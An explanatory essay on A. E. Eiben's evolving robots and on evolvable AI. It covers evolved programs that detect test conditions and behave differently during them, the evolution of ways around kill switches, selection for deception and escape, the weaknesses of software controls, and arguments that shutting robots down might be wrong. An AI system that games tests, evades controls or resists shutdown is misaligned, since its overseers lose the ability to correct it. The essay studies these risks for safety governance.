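The risk from robots multiplying depends mainly on who controls reproduction. A Type 2 system could evolve without an end point, but people help build every robot, so their work limits the population. In Type 3, reproduction is automatic, but breeders can still limit the population by choosing few parents. Type 4 has neither limit unless the designers build one in.

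Maladaptation, by contrast, can occur in a fully supervised process, because a badly chosen fitness function is enough to cause it. Lehman and colleagues recount how Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk or crawl in 1994. He selected for average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained their speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. Lehman and colleagues believe that this gap between what researchers mean to select for and what they select for is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution.

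Sims could see the mistake and correct it because he was supervising. Rain-forest breeders could do the same, but only for behaviour that appears in their mock-up. If they test a robot in a garden without cars, they will not see that it cuts up tyres. Because breeding ends with mass production, any flaw that the breeders miss will be in every copy.

Even a test that covers the right behaviour can fail. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that were faster than their parents. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, but the programs began to use their speed-raising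 tricks only some of the time, so some still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see a related weakness in breeding AI systems. As the systems become more complex, breeders have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, whose commentary they are answering, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that breeding has made domesticated animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI systems for intelligence could make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. Robot breeding would carry the same risk to the extent that it produces the intelligence Eiben wants.

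Domination depends more on contact with people than on open-ended evolution. Eiben's most open-ended example, a colony on an uninhabited planet, would have nobody to dominate. If breeders perfected a household robot and sold millions of them, the robots could influence many lives without evolving further. Continued evolution would increase the risk because the robots could become more capable after their release. The ethics paper argues for this risk mostly by analogy with parent and child, so it is harder to assess than the other two.

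The line between supervised and unsupervised evolution is also less sharp than the table suggests. If a breeder approves every pairing that a program proposes, a Type 3 system is effectively Type 4. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, raise a similar problem for AI systems. They find the distinction between controlled breeding and an open ecosystem useful, but think it will be hard to use in governance until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

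### Forecasts that need not be exact

Eiben and his three co-authors hope that simulations can preview where a robot population is heading. Robots are in some ways easier to study than animals, since people can record their messages, movements and sensor readings, and even what happens inside their controllers. In the July paper, Eiben suggests following how a population changes by tracking measurable traits, such as the symmetry of the bodies and the density of the neural networks. He considers it impossible to build and run such systems without understanding them.

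According to the ethics paper, predicting the evolution of robots in the real world is "currently beyond reach". The practical obstacles are collecting enough data and having the computing power to process it. Other obstacles may be fundamental, because new behaviour can emerge when evolving robots interact in a changing and partly unknown environment. Lehman and colleagues mention a related result from computer science, that the only way to determine the outcome of many programs is to run them. Forecasters could run a simulation many times while a fabricator builds a single generation, but because of the reality gap, the simulated evolution could drift further from the real one with every generation.

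The authors reply that simulations of weather and epidemics are useful without being accurate in every detail. This answers some questions well. If 300 of 1,000 simulated populations evolve robots that damage each other, the breeders have a reason to change the fitness function, even though no run shows exactly which robots will appear. The comparison is weaker when an old trait gains a new use. A simulation of feathered dinosaurs that modelled heat but left out air resistance could never have predicted flight. Weather forecasters know they are predicting rain, wind and temperature, and they can check each forecast within days. Robot forecasters may not know what to look for, and they have no record of tested forecasts yet.

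## How Eiben weighs the promise against the risks

As long as nobody can reliably predict how a robot population will evolve, it is important to be able to stop it. Eiben thinks the risks should limit how engineers build evolving robots, but he doesn't see them as a reason not to build them. His main condition is a restriction on where the robots may reproduce.

### From a kill switch to a birth clinic

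In 2012, Eiben and colleagues called it "highly irresponsible" to expose people to runaway evolution. They considered isolating the system, as laboratories do with dangerous germs, but this would defeat the purpose of robot companions, waste-eating organisms or medical nano-robots, which have to work among people or inside them. For such cases they demanded a "kill switch" that lets human supervisors shut the system down. They noted that synthetic biologists were already working on suicide genes and other forms of programmed cell death. They also warned that the system might evolve a way around the switch, which they called the "Jurassic Park problem".

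Eiben was still asking for a general stop button in May 2016, when he presented the robot baby at a technology festival in Utrecht. According to the IT news site Computable, he said that scientists must be able to destroy their own work if it threatens to go wrong. He also conceded that nobody can ever rule out the misuse of research. That possibility seriously limits any stop button, which only helps if the person in charge wants to press it.

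By 2017 he had tied the switch to a particular place, telling Geluk that his team had chosen a single birth clinic for ethical reasons. He considered it too dangerous for robots to lay eggs or become pregnant in the wild, because nobody could control them. He could accept more than one clinic, but not robots that give birth anywhere. He also thought robots should never be able to build or alter a clinic themselves.

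The rule has changed little since then. The ethics paper of November 2021 lists "centralized, externalized reproduction" first among its precautions. In the undated interview with Rijcken, Eiben also rejects reproduction by cell division and insists that people build only systems with a central production unit. Robots could still choose their own mates under this rule. Two could meet in a forest and combine their genotypes, as the 2012 paper envisaged, but only the clinic could turn the new genotype into a robot.

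The later switch also does less than a suicide gene, which the 2012 paper used as its model. A suicide gene kills the organism that carries it, whereas closing the clinic only prevents further births.

### What closing the clinic would stop

A single clinic lets its operators count every robot, limit how many they make per day, test newborns before releasing them, and halt evolution by shutting down production. Animal reproduction has no such central point of control.

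The robots that already exist would keep running. Eiben told Rijcken that they "may not drop down 'dead' immediately", but would at least have no more offspring. Suppose a clinic makes two robots a day, at Eiben's rate of 12 hours each, and every robot lasts 200 days. There would be 400 robots when the clinic closed, and 200 of them would still be working 100 days later. Closing the clinic would be good enough if the population were growing too fast, but much less useful if the robots were already cutting up car tyres. People would therefore also need a way to switch off individual robots, which Eiben said in 2017 they must have.

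Closing the clinic would not stop the robots' brains from changing either. Adult robots can keep learning, and Eiben told Geluk that robots can take over each other's "brains" by wifi and combine the received code with their own. If robots copy more often from successful neighbours, their brains will evolve even without new bodies. Centralized reproduction therefore controls the evolution of bodies much better than the evolution of brains.

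### Values, tests and the cost of strictness

The ethics paper also considers value loading, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers would build values into the robots that keep them from pursuing goals dangerous to people. For example, the robots could be built not to want to reproduce outside the clinic. But mutation and crossover can change these values as the population evolves. The authors therefore want the clinic to check that each newborn still has them, and they call for new ways to combine fixed values with adaptable features.

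Somebody also has to choose the values. Eiben remarked in 2017 that every country has its own views about which norms a robot should follow.

Testing newborns also wastes construction time when the test rejects harmless robots. Suppose that one newborn in 10,000 is harmful, and that a test catches 95% of harmful robots but rejects 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 newborns, it would probably catch the one harmful robot and would reject about 500 harmless ones. At 12 hours per robot, the clinic would have spent 250 days building those 500. The ethics paper suggests examining the genotype before construction, which would save most of that time. But a genotype does not show what a robot will learn or how it will behave among other robots.

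The authors expect evolving robots to adapt around any fixed safeguard. People would have to keep revising their safeguards, which the paper compares to an arms race between species that evolve together. This would be demanding, because most safety rules for machines, such as crash tests for cars, assume that the machine will not change or have descendants that behave differently.

These difficulties underlie the question Eiben could not answer for Rijcken: how to limit evolution without disabling it. He is confident that an adaptive process can in principle be kept within ethical borders, and says that scientists must develop the technology to do so. But every restriction removes some designs that might have been useful. Breeders need evolution mainly because they don't know exactly which designs are safe and useful, so they cannot know how much they lose with each restriction.

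### Who is responsible for an evolved robot?

If an evolved robot injures someone, the engineers can say that they never designed it. The ethics paper uses the term "responsibility gap" for when somebody should take responsibility for a serious risk but there is no obvious candidate. This includes responsibility for taking precautions before anything goes wrong, as well as for harm that has already happened.

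Maternowska (2023), in *Dylematy etyczne związane z ewolucją robotów*, a Polish article that builds on the ethics paper, distinguishes four such gaps, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci:

- Blame: nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm.
- Moral accountability: the people who use a system cannot explain its decisions to those affected, like a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that AI helped to make.
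- Public accountability: officials rely on private systems that the public cannot easily examine.
- Active responsibility: engineers and managers see only the technical benefits and overlook their duty to prevent harm.

Second-order engineering mainly widens the first gap, while Eiben addresses the last by calling for early awareness. Maternowska also notes that bureaucracies and corporations can create gaps in blame without any learning machines, because so many people contribute to their actions. A large robot evolution project would have gaps from both the learning machines and the number of people involved.

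To close the gap, Eiben and his co-authors draw on the "track-and-trace" account of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. The tracking condition requires the system to behave in line with human values and interests. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands both how the process works and what it means morally and socially. They add that people should be able to monitor the process, as they can follow a parcel in transit.

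They think their precautions go a long way towards tracking, because the clinic would show how many robots of each type exist, simulations would show where evolution is heading, and people could use the switch if it was heading the wrong way. This seems too generous. Seeing that robots are acting against human interests, and then making no more of them, does not make robots act in line with those interests. The same paper also describes the simulations as beyond reach.

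The authors are more cautious about tracing. They say that nobody yet understands or controls the evolutionary process well enough, although research on evolving robots could change that. They also find it unclear how far the designers of an evolutionary system are responsible for its effects several generations later. Complete family trees would help investigators find where a harmful trait came from, but would not show that anyone could have foreseen its effects.

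Centralized reproduction offers a simpler partial remedy. Because every robot comes from a known clinic, a law could make the clinic's operator pay for any damage the robot causes, even if the operator could not have foreseen it. Some legal systems treat the keepers of dangerous animals in much the same way. Such a law would determine who compensates the victims, but not who deserves blame.

### May people use the switch?

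The precautions depend on people being free to stop the robots. In 2017 Eiben was already asking whether it is ethical simply to switch robots off, whether intelligent robots will have rights, and who decides. He joked about robots claiming holidays, but added that such questions become less silly as robots become more like people.

The ethics paper gives two reasons why people might come to regard evolving robots as a form of life that deserves moral consideration. The first is that the robots move, consume energy and reproduce, and the paper calls reproduction the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology. The second is that they are products of evolution, not just of human design. People might then feel obligations towards them as they do towards whales, dogs and cats, and might see using the shutdown switch as killing them rather than turning off a machine.

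Neither reason is strong on its own. Bacteria reproduce and have evolved, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill them with antibiotics. People care about whales and dogs largely because these animals can suffer, and a robot could evolve for many generations without acquiring that ability. The paper mostly describes what people may come to feel about the robots rather than what they would owe them. Those feelings may still make the system less safe, because an operator who believes that the switch kills may hesitate to use it.

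The objection also applies differently to different switches. Closing the clinic harms no existing robot, so someone who cares only about individual robots could accept it. But the paper is about the whole population, which it proposes to see as a species. Anyone who thinks a species has a claim to continue would object to closing the clinic for good, just as they would object to sterilising every whale. Eiben cannot easily dismiss this view, because he wants the criteria for life to depend more on function than on material.

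### Warnings and reassurances

Eiben ended his interview with Rijcken by warning that emergent intelligence and second-order engineering have "very significant risks". He said engineers have to address these risks from the beginning because it will be too late once they occur. Yet VU Amsterdam, on an undated page about whether robots are taking over, reports him as saying that increasingly intelligent robots do not threaten humanity. The reasons it quotes are that robots, unlike humans, do not act out of self-preservation, and that they lack self-awareness.

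The first reason fits badly with the Triangle of Life, in which a mature robot "tries to survive", as *Real-World Robot Evolution* puts it. Eiben also told Rijcken that a colony on another planet must adapt to survive and operate for a long time before it starts on tasks such as building houses. Such robots would have to preserve themselves, at least in their behaviour, or the project would fail.

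The second reason may hold for today's robots, but it conflicts with his aim. He considers self-awareness essential to genuine intelligence, so if he succeeds, his robots will be self-aware and the reassurance will no longer apply.

On the most charitable reading, Eiben means different things by similar words. A robot that drives to its charger when the battery runs low is trying to survive in an engineer's sense, without fearing death or wanting to live. When he denies that robots act out of self-preservation "like humans do", he may mean only that they lack the human motive. His denial also concerns only intelligence, not uncontrolled reproduction, which he does consider a serious risk. He offers the central birth clinic as "my solution to prevent our creations from taking over". On this reading, he thinks intelligent robots are no threat to humanity as long as people control their reproduction.

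That makes his statements consistent, but the condition is easy to miss, and it may not be sufficient, because a robot can do harm without a human motive. The maladapted robots in the ethics paper hurt people because people are in the way of a task, and such robots could do so even if they all came from a supervised clinic.

### Nobody at the switch

The condition is hardest to meet in the colony on another planet, which Eiben told Rijcken would be neither directed nor controlled. In the same interview he insists that every evolving system have a central production unit. The two statements are compatible because the colony would have its own unit, and only selection and daily operation would be free of control. His description does not specify who would shut the unit down.

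People on Earth could stop the clinic by radio. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, far less than the 12 hours it takes to make a robot. Knowing when to send the signal is harder, because the operators would depend on data from the colony they are judging. Engineers could instead program the clinic to stop automatically when the population reaches a set limit. This would prevent overpopulation but would not detect unforeseen kinds of harm.

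A stricter solution would be a clinic that needs new permission from Earth for every batch of robots and stops production if the permission doesn't arrive. This would be the safest switch but also the one most likely to stop evolution by accident, since a broken antenna could end the whole colony.

In 2017 Eiben said that robots should never be able to build or alter a birth clinic, but on a planet without people, only robots could repair one. If the clinic breaks down before the mission ends, either robots must be allowed to repair it or the colony will die out. The colony is also meant to make the planet habitable for people, so the planet would not stay empty if the mission succeeded.

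### Evolvable AI and the same rule

Other researchers have reached a similar rule for AI in general. In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

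According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their most important recommendation is central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and this control has to be "absolute and complete". In a press release, the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium (KVAB, 2026) likewise calls for strict and complete human control when AI agents replicate themselves.

The close resemblance to Eiben's rule does not show that he influenced them, since anyone who starts from the fact that no authority controls reproduction in nature could arrive at the same remedy. Eiben's colony also differs in that it would combine the open selection of an ecosystem with the controlled reproduction of a breeder, so it fits neither scenario entirely. The two groups also disagree about how good the control has to be. Eiben and his co-authors accept an arms race with the robots and want people to stay ahead in it.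 Müller and his co-authors want to avoid such a race, because imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If they are right, the need to keep revising a safeguard is already a bad sign.

The two groups agree about timing. In their reply to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Eiben makes the same point when he says that it will be too late once the risks occur. Boudry considers the danger less imminent, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he notes one point of agreement with them, that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and concentrates too much on human-level intelligence.

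Centralized reproduction is "cost-effective" for robots because it is almost free at present. No robot can make its own motors, so all of them have to come from some kind of workshop anyway. The ethics paper mentions another barrier, which is controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. The only such ingredient for software is computing power, which is available in many places. People also routinely copy software when they install it and back it up, and closing a data centre does not delete the copies on other people's computers.

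Some of the clinic's functions nevertheless have counterparts in software, and Rana and Singh propose several for powerful AI agents. The table compares their measures with what a clinic does and gives the most obvious weakness of each measure.

| What the clinic does | Counterpart in software | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts births | Records of descent for models, prompts, memories and tools | Misses copies whose owners keep no records |
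| Limits births per day | A ban on agents that obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves | Depends on every provider enforcing it |
| Tests newborns | Fixed thresholds that a system must meet before release | The system may change after release |
| Stops reproduction | Signed variants whose permission to run can be withdrawn | Works only on computers that check the signature |

The third weakness already arises in practice. Rana and Singh cite work on an AI agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Such an agent can change substantially without anything that counts as a birth, so a test of newborns would miss the change. They therefore propose checking whether each system has a complete evolutionary loop, meaning that it can create new instances, pass on its changes, vary, undergo selection and act on its environment.

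Eiben's rule can still be an aim for software, but software lacks the physical bottleneck that makes the rule easy to enforce. His own robots have the same weakness once they exchange controllers by wifi. A clinic can decide which bodies exist, but to control which brains spread among them, its operators would need the same kinds of records and permissions that developers of AI agents need.
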